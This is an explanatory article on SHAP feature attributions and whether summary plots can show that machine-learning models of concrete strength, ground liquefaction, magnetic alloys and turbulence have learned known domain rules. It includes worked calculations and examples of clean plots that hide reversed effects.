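# Can SHAP plots confirm that a black-box model has learned known domain rules?

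## What SHAP values are and how a summary plot is read

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. It gives each input to a prediction a number, and these numbers add up to the difference between that prediction and the model's average prediction. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced the method in 2017, building on a rule for dividing joint earnings that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Engineers and scientists often plot the numbers for a whole dataset and compare the pattern with what their field already knows. If the plot for an earthquake model appears to show predicted damage rising with the strength of shaking, they may conclude that the model has learned that stronger shaking does more damage. How far the plot supports that conclusion depends on what the numbers measure and how people read the plot.

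### Why a model can be a black box

A predictive model is a function that takes the values of several features (input variables such as the water content of a soil or the depth of the groundwater) and returns a prediction. A training algorithm chooses the function by fitting it to recorded cases. A linear model is easy to interpret. It multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, so a coefficient of −3 means that one more unit of the feature lowers the prediction by 3, whatever the values of the other features. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that the most widely used kinds of model, ensembles of decision trees and deep neural networks, can't be interpreted this way, because they perform too many operations for anyone to work out a feature's role from the parameters.

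Even a fairly small model shows the difficulty. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2024), in *Explainable AI models for predicting liquefaction-induced lateral spreading*, studied lateral spreading, the sideways movement of ground that an earthquake has temporarily turned liquid. Using data from 6,505 sites in Christchurch, New Zealand, after the 2011 earthquake, they built a model that predicts whether a site moved by more than about 0.3 metres. Its five features are distance to the nearest river, ground slope, elevation, groundwater depth and peak ground acceleration, a measure of how hard the ground shook. The model was right for 84 per cent of the sites kept out of training.

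The Christchurch model uses XGBoost. Each of its 52 decision trees sends a site through up to six yes-or-no splits (such as whether the groundwater is shallower than some depth) to an end point that holds a number, and the model adds up the numbers from all the trees. Each tree can have up to 64 end points, for a total of up to 3,328. Groundwater depth can appear in many of the splits, often below splits on other features, so the effect of a deeper water table at a site depends on the site's other values. "Black box" here means that no single number in the model gives a feature's effect the way a coefficient would, although anyone with the file can inspect every split.

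### The Shapley formula

Shapley's rule is a way to divide what people produce together. Suppose a firm's profit on any day depends on which employees come to work, and the profit is known for every possible group. Each employee's share is the extra profit when that person joins a group, averaged over all the groups the person could join. SHAP treats the features as the employees and the model's prediction as the profit.

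Most trained models need a value for every feature, so SHAP can't simply leave features out. Instead, it uses a value function, written v(S), which gives the model's average prediction when only the features in the set S are known. If S contains every feature, v(S) is the model's prediction for the case. If S is empty, v(S) is the average prediction over some reference data. Every SHAP explanation starts from this average, which is called the base value or expected value.

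With a value function in hand, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ s! (M − s − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the credit assigned to feature i for this one prediction. M is the number of features, S is a set of features that does not include i, and s is the number of features in S. The sum Σ runs over every such set, including the empty one. The second bracket is the change in the average prediction once the value of feature i is known in addition to those of the features in S.

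The first bracket is a weight. If the features are revealed one at a time, the number of possible orders is M! (M factorial). In s! × (M − s − 1)! of these orders, the features in S, and no others, come before feature i. The weight is the share of all orders in which this happens. A feature's SHAP value is the average change when its value is revealed, taken over all orders.

It follows that the contributions have a fixed total. In any order, the average prediction starts at the base value, moves at each step and ends at the model's actual prediction. The steps of that order must add up to the whole distance travelled, and so must their averages:

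φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M = prediction − average prediction

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call this property local accuracy and pair it with missingness and consistency. Missingness means that a feature absent from the explanation gets no credit. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same for every set of other features, that feature's credit must not fall.

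*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) illustrates consistency, the least obvious of these properties, with two small trees that score disease risk. The first tree scores a patient with both fever and cough 80 and everyone else 0. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average score is 20, and SHAP splits the remaining 60 points for the patient with both symptoms equally, 30 to each. The second tree adds 10 points for any patient with a cough. Cough now matters more, and its SHAP value rises from 30 to 35. An older method, which credits each split in turn along the patient's path down the tree, lowers cough's credit from 40 to 25 only because the second tree splits on cough first.

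Lundberg and Lee proved that, once the value function is fixed, the Shapley formula is the only additive way of dividing the credit that has all three properties. The theorem leaves the choice of value function open, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes when restating it.

### A worked example with three features

Hsiao and colleagues explain the calculation with an invented model that scores the risk of lateral spreading from 0 to 100. It has three features. The site in question lies 150 metres from the river, has a peak ground acceleration of 0.35 g (35 per cent of the acceleration of gravity) and has groundwater at a depth of 1.5 metres. The model gives it a score of 60. The average predictions for every set of known features are these:

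| Known features | Average predicted risk |
|---|---:|
| None | 50 |
| Distance | 70 |
| Shaking | 5 |
| Groundwater depth | 20 |
| Distance and shaking | 50 |
| Distance and groundwater depth | 45 |
| Shaking and groundwater depth | 40 |
| All three | 60 |

Three features can arrive in six orders. Take the order distance, shaking, groundwater depth. Learning the distance moves the score from 50 to 70, a step of +20. Learning the shaking as well moves it from 70 to 50, a step of −20, and learning the groundwater depth moves it from 50 to 60, a step of +10. The other five orders work in the same way:

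| Order of arrival | Distance | Shaking | Groundwater depth | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Distance, shaking, groundwater | +20 | −20 | +10 | +10 |
| Distance, groundwater, shaking | +20 | +15 | −25 | +10 |
| Shaking, distance, groundwater | +45 | −45 | +10 | +10 |
| Shaking, groundwater, distance | +20 | −45 | +35 | +10 |
| Groundwater, distance, shaking | +25 | +15 | −30 | +10 |
| Groundwater, shaking, distance | +20 | +20 | −30 | +10 |
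| **Average (SHAP value)** | **+25** | **−10** | **−5** | **+10** |

The formula gives the same result without a list of orders. With three features, the weight is 1/3 when no other feature is known, 1/6 when one particular other feature is known and 1/3 when both others are known:

- Distance: (1/3)(70 − 50) + (1/6)(50 − 5) + (1/6)(45 − 20) + (1/3)(60 − 40) = 25
- Shaking: (1/3)(5 − 50) + (1/6)(50 − 70) + (1/6)(40 − 20) + (1/3)(60 − 45) = −10
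- Groundwater depth: (1/3)(20 − 50) + (1/6)(45 − 70) + (1/6)(40 − 5) + (1/3)(60 − 50) = −5

The three values sum to 10, which is the site's score of 60 minus the average of 50. The −10 for shaking is an average over the six orders. The shaking value raises the score in three of them and lowers it in the other three.

SHAP values are in the units of the model's output, which for a classifier are often not probabilities. For a two-class XGBoost model, SHAP's software by default explains the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no". The real Christchurch model has a base value of −0.369, which corresponds to a probability of about 41 per cent, close to the share of training sites that spread. One site 6 metres from the river has a log-odds output of 2.603, or a 93.1 per cent probability of spreading, so its five SHAP values must sum to 2.603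 − (−0.369) = 2.972.

### Two ways to fill in the unknown features

The invented example starts from a finished table of average predictions. In practice, producing that table requires choosing which values to feed the model in place of the unknown ones. Two ways of choosing them are the most common.

Interventional SHAP, also called marginal SHAP, fills in the unknown features from background data regardless of the known ones. To find the average prediction when only the distance of 150 metres is known, one takes a set of background sites, sets each site's distance to 150 metres, leaves shaking and groundwater depth unchanged, runs the model on all of them and averages the results. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes this as breaking the dependence between the known features and the rest. "Interventional" refers to changing the model's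 inputs, not the sites themselves.

Conditional SHAP, also called observational SHAP, fills in the unknown features with values that typically accompany the known ones. In the same example, the shaking and groundwater values would be typical of sites 150 metres from a river. The value v(S) is the model's expected output given the known values. Since a dataset rarely has many cases that match the known values exactly, the analyst usually has to estimate how the features vary together, for instance by assuming a multivariate normal distribution.

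The two definitions give the same values when the known and unknown features are statistically independent, but can give different values when the features are correlated. Published descriptions do not always make clear which definition they use. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, defined the values through conditional expectations but proposed approximating them by assuming that the features are independent, which amounts to the interventional calculation. Hsiao and colleagues likewise write the conditional formula but describe replacing the unknown features with values sampled from the dataset.

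### From the 2017 method to TreeSHAP

Researchers had used Shapley values to explain individual predictions before 2017. That year, Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing explanation methods share one form, a base value plus one number per feature, and that the uniqueness theorem applies to the whole class. They also proposed Kernel SHAP, which estimates the values for any model by running it on many combinations of known and unknown features and fitting a weighted linear regression to the results.

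The computing time for an exact calculation grows quickly, because each added feature doubles the number of sets of features. Five features have 32 sets and thirty have more than a billion. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee published in 2018, avoids this doubling in computing time for models built from decision trees. It goes through each tree and tracks what proportion of all the sets, grouped by size, would reach each end point. This gives exact Shapley values for a particular value function. In their test, explaining a model with 1,000 trees and 100 features took 0.08 seconds.

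The original TreeSHAP needs no background data. Where a tree splits on a known feature, the algorithm follows the branch that the case would take. Where the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights each by the number of training cases that went down it. This is meant to estimate conditional SHAP values, but *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) describes the approximation as imperfect. A second version uses a background dataset to compute interventional values. Recent releases of the SHAP software use the interventional version if the user supplies background data and the original if not, so the term "TreeSHAP values" alone does not specify the value function.

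### The three standard plots

Calculating SHAP values for a whole dataset produces a large table. For the Christchurch model, the table has five values for each of 6,505 sites, or 32,525 in all. Researchers usually present such a table in three kinds of plot.

The summary plot, or beeswarm plot, has one row per feature, with one dot per case in each row. A dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value of that feature for that case, with positive contributions to the right of zero and negative ones to the left. Dots that would overlap pile up vertically, so a row is thicker where a contribution is more common. Height within a row has no other meaning. A dot's colour shows the feature's own value, usually from blue for low to red for high. Low and high are relative to the dataset, so a red dot in the distance row is a site far from the river compared with the other Christchurch sites. According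 to the documentation for SHAP's *beeswarm plot*, the plot shows ten features by default, with the largest average contribution at the top.

The bar chart reduces each row to one number, the mean of the absolute SHAP values. Hsiao and colleagues report 0.84 for peak ground acceleration, the highest of the five features, 0.66 for elevation and 0.19 for slope. Because absolute values have no sign, the chart ranks features without showing whether they raise or lower predictions. It also doesn't distinguish small, frequent effects from large, rare ones. A feature that contributes 0.1 at each of 100 sites has the same bar as one that contributes 10 at a single site and 0 at the other 99. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, recommend the summary plot partly because it distinguishes these cases, and describe it as showing the "magnitude, prevalence, and direction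 of a feature's effect".

A dependence plot shows a single feature, with its value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. Each dot is one case. The plot can reveal thresholds and curves that a summary plot shows only as a colour gradient. In a model of mortality that Lundberg and colleagues trained on American health-survey data, the plot for systolic blood pressure shows the level at which the predicted risk begins to climb. It also shows that people with the same reading of 180 can have quite different SHAP values, because the model attaches more risk to high blood pressure in the young than in the old. This vertical spread is a sign of interaction, meaning that one feature's effect on the prediction depends on the value of another. The SHAP documentation, which calls the dependence plot a *scatter plot*, suggests colouring the dots by a second feature to find out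 which one is involved.

### Red on the right, blue on the left

The most important pattern for checking a model is a row in the summary plot with red dots on the right and blue dots on the left. It means that, in the plotted cases, high values of the feature had positive SHAP values and low values had negative ones. Averaged over all the orders in which the features could be revealed, learning a high value therefore raised the model's average prediction, and learning a low value lowered it.

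People usually read more into the pattern, taking it to mean that the model predicts a higher outcome as the feature increases. On this reading, a row with the colours reversed means that the model predicts a lower outcome as the feature increases, and a row with mixed colours means that there is no simple direction. The SHAP documentation interprets its own example this way. In a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, the blue dots for age lie to the left, and the documentation concludes that young people are less likely to earn that much. Hsiao and colleagues interpret two of the Christchurch rows in the same way. Sites less than 0.175 kilometres from the river have SHAP values above +2 for distance, and sites more than 1.71 kilometres away have values below −2. Shallow groundwater has positive values and deep groundwater has negative ones. Hsiao and colleagues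 judge both patterns to agree with domain knowledge. The row for shaking contradicts domain knowledge, with large negative values at the most strongly shaken sites.

Some researchers turn the colour pattern into a score. Ismaili, Jnglin Wills and Beucler (2026), in *Machine Learning of Vertical Fluxes by Unresolved Midlatitude Mesoscale Processes*, trained a neural network to predict how small-scale weather carries heat, moisture and momentum up and down through the atmosphere. For each feature, they multiply the SHAP value by +1 where the feature is above its training average and by −1 where it is below, then average the results over all cases. A row with red on the right and blue on the left gets a positive score. They think scientists may also learn something about the physics from the signs of SHAP values, because the signs show which way the outputs respond to a small change in a feature.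 This is the strongest form of the usual reading, since it is a claim about how the prediction would change if someone changed the input.

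## How SHAP plots are used to check a model, and the argument behind the check

In many concrete studies, researchers use the summary plot to check a model. Engineers rate concrete mainly by its compressive strength, the pressure a hardened sample withstands before it breaks, measured in megapascals (MPa). According to Abrams' law, strength falls as the ratio of water to cement rises, because surplus water leaves pores in the hardened material. Strength also grows with curing age as the cement continues to react with the water, a process called hydration, which slows over time. If a model has learned both rules, the plot should show red dots on the left in the row for the water-cement ratio and on the right in the row for age.

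### Checking a model against Abrams' law

In *Improving Concrete Strength Prediction with Domain-Informed Feature Engineering and Machine Learning*, Hossain (2026) looked for this pattern in a well-known dataset of 1,030 concrete mixes that I-Cheng Yeh compiled in 1998. Each record lists the amounts of seven ingredients, the curing age and the measured strength. Hossain added calculated features, including the water-cement ratio, the logarithm of age and the total binder (cement, fly ash and slag), and trained ten kinds of model on 80 per cent of the mixes.

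The most accurate model used gradient boosting, which adds decision trees one at a time so that each corrects the errors of those before it. Its R², the share of the variation in measured strength that its predictions account for, was 0.904 on the other 20 per cent. Its average R² was lower, at 0.757, in ten-fold cross-validation, which holds out a different tenth of the data each time. The model's accuracy therefore depended a good deal on which mixes Hossain held out.

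Binder, water-cement ratio and age had the most influence in the SHAP summary plot. The red dots were on the right for binder and age and on the left for the water-cement ratio. Hossain also drew partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction when one feature is set to the same value in every case, across a range of values. Predicted strength fell steadily as the water-cement ratio rose, and it levelled off after about 90 days of curing. Hossain concludes that machine-learning models "capture true physical mechanisms" of strength development and do not rely only on correlations in the data. Yet strength was already correlated with these features in the same directions in the raw data, at +0.61 for binder, +0.55 for the logarithm of age and −0.50 for the water-cement ratio.

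Other researchers have drawn both stronger and weaker conclusions from the same 1,030 mixes. Ekanayake, Meddage and Rathnayake (2022), in *A novel approach to explain the black-box nature of machine learning*, trained an XGBoost model with an R² of 0.95. Its predictions rose with age and cement content and fell with water content. They describe this agreement with the known behaviour of concrete as "validating the causality of ML predictions". Zhen, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Concrete Strength Regression Based on Machine Learning with Feature Contribution Visualization*, used an XGBoost model with an R² of 0.920. In its summary plot, predicted strength rose with more cement, slag and superplasticizer (an additive that lets a mix flow with less water) and fell with more sand or gravel. They write that the findings "validate the model's predictive logic".

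A claim about causality in concrete is different from a claim about the model's predictive logic. SHAP values come from the model's predictions, so they are direct evidence only about the model.

Newer papers also present SHAP as a means of validation in their stated aims and titles. Maori, Widiastuti and Hidayati (2026), in *Interpretable XGBoost-Based Explainable AI Model for Concrete Compressive Strength Prediction*, offer SHAP as a way for engineers to interpret and validate their model. Jibril, Malami and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic model validation and interpretation with SHAP for machine learning models*, apply it to 624 records of a cement-free concrete made with fly ash. The title of a paper by al-Bashiti and Naser (2022), *Verifying domain knowledge and theories on Fire-induced spalling of concrete*, reverses the inference by using explainable AI to verify what engineers believe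 about concrete that breaks apart in a fire. A single match between a plot and a rule can't support both inferences, because a rule trusted on the strength of the plot can't also be the reason to trust the model.

### More cautious conclusions

Chakma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning Analysis of Temperature Effects on Mechanical Strength*, collected 1,204 records of fibre-reinforced concrete from published experiments, at temperatures from −60 to 1,200 °C. Their two best models, gradient boosting and XGBoost, each had an R² of 0.90 on held-out data. Their SHAP summary plots were much alike. In both, high temperatures, high water-to-binder ratios and more water mostly lowered predicted strength, while more cement and superplasticizer generally raised it. Chakma and colleagues infer from this similarity that both models found a coherent correlation between the inputs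 and strength, a modest conclusion because it does not claim a mechanism. The agreement is also weaker support than it may seem, because both models are boosted trees trained on the same 80 per cent of the data.

He, Li and Gong (2026) conducted the largest and most careful of these studies, *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration*. They collected 3,053 strength records from 136 studies of alkali-activated slag, a binder that replaces Portland cement with ground slag and an alkaline solution. Their nonlinear models reached an R² of up to about 0.94. They base their main interpretation on a Gaussian process, a model that predicts a smooth curve or surface through the data. In its SHAP plots, greater age raised predicted strength and more water lowered it, which they call "in agreement with established domain knowledge". But they interpret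 these effects only as "conditional trends" and use the models only for the kinds of mixes that the data cover.

They also compared SHAP with accumulated local effects (ALE), which measures how predictions change over small steps in a feature, using cases that already lie near each step, and adds up the changes. SHAP associated higher predicted strength with more sodium oxide and with a higher silicate modulus, the ratio of silica to sodium oxide in the alkaline solution. However, the colours in those rows were not in a clean order, because each feature had a best range, beyond which a further increase brought little gain or lowered the prediction. The ALE curves showed this pattern, which someone who took the SHAP result to mean "more is better" would have missed.

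### Magnetic alloys and blurred starlight

Physicists have made similar checks. In *Machine Learning-based estimation and explainable artificial intelligence-supported interpretation of the critical temperature*, Hilgers, Wortmann and Blügel (2023) studied Heusler alloys, a family of compounds that includes many magnets. They trained a model to predict critical temperature, the point above which a magnet loses its magnetic order, using simulated values for 408 compounds. The model was Extra Trees, an ensemble of decision trees with partly random splits, and its test R² was 0.85. One reason they gave for using SHAP was to validate that the model had learned key physical properties and relations.

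The most influential feature was the absolute magnetic moment, the sum of the strengths of the atoms' magnetism regardless of direction. All nine leading features had some connection to magnetism, and higher values of each raised the predicted temperature. Hilgers and colleagues conclude that they rediscovered "dependencies expected from simple physical models" without giving the model that knowledge, though they acknowledge that they chose to include the magnetic features among the inputs. They also point out that the direction for some features is an artefact of how they encoded a property as numbers. For example, the code for a compound's magnetic state is lowest when there is no magnetic order.

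One check on models of optical turbulence leaves out direction. Optical turbulence consists of small fluctuations in the air's refractive index, which blur the view through a telescope. In *OTCliM*, Pierzyna, Basu and Saathof (2025) aimed to estimate its strength over many years from a single year of measurements. They trained 85 gradient boosting models, one for each of five years at each of 17 weather stations in New York State, and tested each model on the other four years. The models were more accurate than a traditional physics-based formula.

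Under the heading "Physical consistency checking using feature importance", Pierzyna and colleagues rank the features by mean absolute SHAP value. Sunlight, heat flow from the ground, cloud cover and the change of wind speed with height (wind shear) were all important, as theory suggests, since rising warm air and wind shear drive turbulence. They conclude that the analysis "confirms the physical consistency of the trained models". But a model that wrongly predicted less turbulence under stronger wind shear could have exactly the same ranking.

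### Five meanings of "the model has learned the rule"

The claim that a model has learned Abrams' law can mean at least five things, and it may be true of a model in one sense but not in another.

The least demanding claim is that the model has the right average trend, meaning that its predicted strength, averaged over many mixes, falls as the water-cement ratio rises. Hossain's partial dependence plot shows such a trend directly, because every point on the curve is an average over the mixes.

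An average can hide exceptions. Suppose that 10 more kilograms of water per cubic metre lower a model's prediction by 5 MPa for 900 mixes and raise it by 5 MPa for another 100. The average change is −4 MPa, so the trend is right, but the model is wrong about one mix in ten. A stricter meaning is therefore that the model has the right direction for every input. On this meaning, adding water to any mix, with the other ingredients and the age held fixed, never raises the predicted strength. If f is the model, and mixes x and x′ differ only in that x′ contains more water, then

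f(x′) ≤ f(x)

This is a directional rule, and one counterexample is enough to show that the model violates it. Zhen and colleagues also drew individual conditional expectation curves, which come closer to testing such rules than a summary plot does. Each curve shows how the prediction for a single mix changes as one feature varies, but the curves cover only the mixes plotted.

Some rules are conditions and have no simple direction. In the Heusler data, a small absolute magnetic moment rules out a high critical temperature, while a large moment allows a high temperature without guaranteeing it. Hilgers and colleagues write this as a ceiling:

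critical temperature ≤ C × absolute magnetic moment

where C is a constant. They found the ceiling by plotting the data themselves, not the SHAP values. A model that has learned it should keep its predictions below the ceiling whatever the values of the other features. Blue dots on the left of the row for magnetic moment do not establish this. If a small moment contributes −300 degrees to a prediction and the other features contribute +400, the prediction ends up 100 degrees above average and may break through the ceiling. The same difficulty arises with any rule that requires several features to have certain values at once, because each row of the plot covers one feature.

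A fourth meaning is that the model has the right functional form, so that its predictions change by the right amount and not just in the right direction. *MAST* (2026), a method for combining cheap approximate data with expensive accurate data, uses a generalised version of Abrams' law fitted to strength data from Yeh's collection. Leaving out the terms for the other ingredients, the formula is

strength ∝ (water-cement ratio + 1)^−0.815 × (age in days + 1)^0.292

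With everything else fixed, adding enough water to raise the ratio from 0.4 to 0.6 multiplies the strength by (1.6/1.4)^−0.815, or about 0.90, a fall of 10 per cent. Going from 7 to 28 days of curing multiplies it by (29/8)^0.292, or about 1.46. A model in which the same extra water cut strength by 2 or 40 per cent would have the wrong form, but its summary plot could show the colours in the same order. A dependence plot shows the shape better, but one would still have to compare it with the formula.

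Finally, learning the rule can mean that predictions stay right outside the training conditions. Suppose Abrams' law still holds for mixes wetter than any in the training data. The wettest of the 1,030 mixes has 247 kilograms of water per cubic metre. A tree-based model like that of Zhen and colleagues places its splits between values found in the training data, so it has no split on water above 247 kilograms. Even if it follows the law perfectly within the data, it would give a mix with 300 kilograms the same prediction as an otherwise identical mix with 247.

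Moving a model to a new dataset is a practical test of this last meaning. *Prediction of Compressive Strength of Concrete Using Explainable Machine Learning Models* (Materials, 2025) describes a boosted-tree model trained on 223 mixes from the laboratory of a Beijing subway project. All the samples were 28 days old, so the model had no feature for age. Its SHAP plots showed the expected overall directions for cement and water, and its R² was 0.94 on held-out mixes from the same laboratory. On 175 comparable mixes from Yeh's collection, also 28 days old and without slag, its R² was 0.90. On a larger set of 311 that included older concrete, its R² was 0.75, and the typical error rose from 3.6 to 7.0 MPa. The model could not account for the strength that concrete gains after 28 days, and its SHAP plots could not have shown that age was missing because they only cover features the model has.

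### The argument in five premises

Hossain goes straight from the plot to the conclusion that the model captures the physics. Written out for the water-cement ratio, the step needs five premises:

1. **The plot shows the direction of the model's response.** Red dots on the left must mean that raising the ratio lowers the prediction. The dots represent different mixes, however, and no dot records what happens when someone changes a single mix.

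2. **The credit belongs to the named feature.** The SHAP values in the row for the ratio must reflect the ratio itself. Hossain's engineered dataset also has water content and the product of cement and water as separate features, so the effect of added water may be spread over several rows.

3. **The pattern reflects the rule and not the sample.** In the data, mixes with a high ratio were weaker on average, for whatever combination of reasons, and the plot may simply repeat this correlation.

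4. **A model that had not learned the rule would probably look different.** If most accurate models of these data would produce the same colours whether or not they followed the rule, a match tells the researcher little.

5. **What holds for the plotted cases holds over the whole input range.** He and colleagues calculated SHAP values for a held-out fifth of their data, about 610 mixes, and Hilgers and colleagues used their training compounds. Either way, most possible combinations of feature values are missing from the plot.

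The conclusion is that the model has learned that strength falls as the water-cement ratio rises. Even if all five premises are true, this conclusion is only probable, because the fourth premise is that a model without the rule would *probably* produce a different plot.

What the conclusion covers depends on what "learned" means. If the first premise is about the model's average response, the argument supports an average trend. To support a directional rule, the premise would have to hold for each mix separately, which is a much stronger claim. The argument doesn't address the size or shape of the response, so it can't establish a functional form. It also can't establish a ceiling like the one for Heusler alloys, because that ceiling limits the whole prediction, not one feature's share of it. If the data define the input range, the conclusion doesn't cover conditions outside the data, such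 as the mix with 300 kilograms of water.

### Why researchers use the check anyway

There is still a good case for the practice, partly because it requires few resources. Ekanayake and colleagues obtained average SHAP values for their XGBoost model "within a few seconds", without making or testing any new concrete. The calculation takes longer for some other models, including the Gaussian process that He and colleagues used, but they made it manageable by estimating the values with 200 background records and checking that this number gave stable results.

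SHAP also works on any model that returns a prediction, so a laboratory can compare a neural network with a set of decision trees without designing a separate check for each. The summary plot can cover all the features at once, so a researcher may notice a problem with a feature that nobody had thought to test.

An accuracy score can't provide this check. The Christchurch model's accuracy did not reveal that strong shaking lowered many of its predictions, but the SHAP plot did. If the researchers had reported only the accuracy, an engineer might have used the model to compare the risk from a weaker and a stronger earthquake, the use for which it was least trustworthy.

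An odd result can also lead researchers to examine their data more closely. In the study of alkali-activated slag, coarse aggregate (gravel or crushed stone) modestly lowered predicted strength in a model without information about specimen size. When He and colleagues added specimen size and other features, the aggregate's contribution became weakly positive. They say the probable cause is that laboratories usually test concrete, which contains coarse aggregate, in larger specimens than pastes and mortars, which do not. Larger specimens tend to break at lower stresses. The correlation between coarse aggregate and specimen size was 0.79. Without the change of sign, they might have attributed the first result to the aggregate itself.

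SHAP plots of the turbulence models suggested a weakness that a separate test then confirmed. The models for rooftop stations in Brooklyn and Queens relied unusually heavily on wind direction, probably because of nearby tall buildings, and the Brooklyn models also used temperature features that almost none of the others used. Pierzyna and colleagues expected models that relied on such site-specific patterns to do poorly elsewhere. When they applied each station's models to the other stations, the urban models transferred less well than the rest.

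## Whether the colour pattern shows the direction of the model's response

The first premise is that red dots on the left of a row mean that raising the feature lowers the prediction. To exclude the effects of correlation, the derivation below assumes that the features are statistically independent, in which case interventional and conditional SHAP agree. It uses the interventional definition, which has become dominant in recent work, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026).

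### How a SHAP value moves when its feature moves

Take one case, and call its feature values x. The interventional value function combines the case's known values with the rest of a background row z:

v(S) = average over z of f(x_S, z_rest)

The SHAP value of feature i is a weighted sum of the differences v(S with i added) − v(S). Suppose someone changes feature i in this case from b to a and leaves the other features alone. The term v(S) stays the same, because there the value of feature i comes from the background. Only the first term moves, so

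φᵢ(a) − φᵢ(b) = Σ weight(S) × average over z of [ f(a, x_S, z_rest) − f(b, x_S, z_rest) ]

This version works for decision trees, whose predictions change in steps. For a smooth model, dividing by a − b and letting the gap shrink gives

slope of φᵢ = Σ weight(S) × average over z of [ slope of f in feature i at (xᵢ, x_S, z_rest) ]

The weights are shares of the possible orders of arrival, so none is negative and they add up to 1. The slope of a SHAP value is therefore a weighted average of the model's slopes. Only one of these is the slope at the case itself, and the rest are slopes at mixtures, which combine some of the case's values with values from other cases.

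With M features, the case itself has a weight of 1/M. For a concrete model with seven ingredients and age, that is one eighth. The mixtures do no harm if the model's slope is the same in all of them, which is true when feature i does not interact with anything. If it interacts with exactly one other feature, the formula reduces to two halves, because the other feature arrives first in half of the orders:

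slope of φ₁ = ½ × (slope of f at the case's own x₂) + ½ × (average slope of f over the background values of x₂)

### What must hold if the model follows the rule

If a model obeys a directional rule everywhere, so that raising feature i never lowers the prediction, then every slope in the average is zero or positive, and so is the slope of the SHAP value. The rule must also hold for the mixtures of feature values that SHAP evaluates. These are ordinary combinations when features are independent, but some may be impossible when features are correlated. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) give the example of a model in which one feature is the product of two others.

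Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this property demand monotonicity, a term from cost-sharing theory. An attribution method has it if, for every model whose output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature in a case never lowers the feature's attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi proved that baseline Shapley, which fills in unknown features from a single reference case, is the only method that satisfies demand monotonicity along with four other conditions and some technical requirements. Interventional SHAP also has the property, because it averages baseline Shapley over many reference cases and averaging preserves demand monotonicity.

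When features are correlated, a feature's conditional SHAP value can fall even though increasing the feature raises the prediction. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of the model 100x + y, where (x, y) is equally likely to be (1, 1), (1, 0) or (0, 1). Changing y from 0 to 1 while x stays at 1 raises the prediction from 100 to 101, but it lowers the conditional SHAP value of y from about +16.1 to −7.9, because y = 1 is evidence that x may be 0. They warn that someone looking at these values might conclude that the model is not monotone.

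If a feature's interventional SHAP value falls as the feature rises, with the other features fixed, the model breaks the rule somewhere. A summary plot doesn't show this directly, because each dot is a different case with its own values of the other features. So the colours can mix to some extent even if the model always follows the rule.

The plot does allow a firm conclusion about the case with the highest value of feature i in the data. Computing its SHAP value involves replacing background values of the feature with one at least as high. In a model that follows the rule, no such replacement lowers the prediction, so the SHAP value must be zero or positive. *Explaining Risks* (2025), on attribution in financial models, lists the general form of this property as individual monotonicity. In the Christchurch model, the most strongly shaken sites had large negative SHAP values for shaking.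 If those values are interventional, they are hard to reconcile with a model in which stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk.

### A reversed rule behind a clean row

The expected colour pattern does not prove that a model follows the domain rule, because an average can be positive when some of its parts are negative. Suppose the rule is that raising x₁ never lowers the outcome, and the model has two independent features, x₁ and x₂. In the 90 per cent of cases where x₂ = 0, the model predicts x₁. In the other 10 per cent, where x₂ = 1, it predicts −0.5 times x₁, which breaks the rule in every case.

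The model's average slope over the background is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85. The SHAP slope for x₁ is therefore (1 + 0.85)/2 = 0.925 in the larger group and (−0.5 + 0.85)/2 = 0.175 in the smaller one. Both are positive. If x₁ averages zero, its SHAP value is this slope times x₁, so every case with an above-average x₁ is to the right of zero and every case with a below-average x₁ is to the left.

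The missing part of the effect is in the other row of the plot. Each column below gives the change for a one-unit rise in x₁:

| Group | Share of cases | Prediction | SHAP value of x₁ | SHAP value of x₂ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| x₂ = 0 | 90% | +1.000 | +0.925 | +0.075 |
| x₂ = 1 | 10% | −0.500 | +0.175 | −0.675 |

In the smaller group, raising x₁ lowers the SHAP value of x₂ by more than it raises that of x₁, although x₂ has not changed. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) illustrates the general point with a model of heart disease. A dependence plot for age shows how the prediction responds to age only if changing age leaves the SHAP values of all the other features unchanged, which in general requires an additive model. Among patients who all had exercise-induced angina, the SHAP value for angina varied from 0.3 to 0.5, so it also depended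 on something else about the patients.

How strong can a reversal be before the sign of the SHAP slope gives it away? Let the slope be 1 in most cases and −r in a share p of them. The SHAP slope in the reversed group is positive whenever

r < (1 − p) / (1 + p)

When p is 10 per cent, a reversed slope of up to about −0.82 does not show in the SHAP values. Stronger reversals do show, but much reduced. In the hypothetical concrete model, extra water lowered the prediction by 5 MPa for 900 mixes and raised it by 5 MPa for 100. If this exception depends on one other feature, extra water raises its own SHAP value by only 0.5 MPa in the 100 exceptional mixes, a tenth of the real effect.

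Exceptions that depend on more features are easier to miss. Suppose the slope is 1 except where x₂ and x₃ both equal 1, where it is −1, and that each independently equals 1 in a fifth of cases. The exception then affects 4 per cent of cases. For those cases, the average slope is 0.92 when neither x₂ nor x₃ is known, 0.6 when one is known and −1 when both are. SHAP weights these three values equally, so the SHAP slope is about +0.17, although the model's slope is −1.

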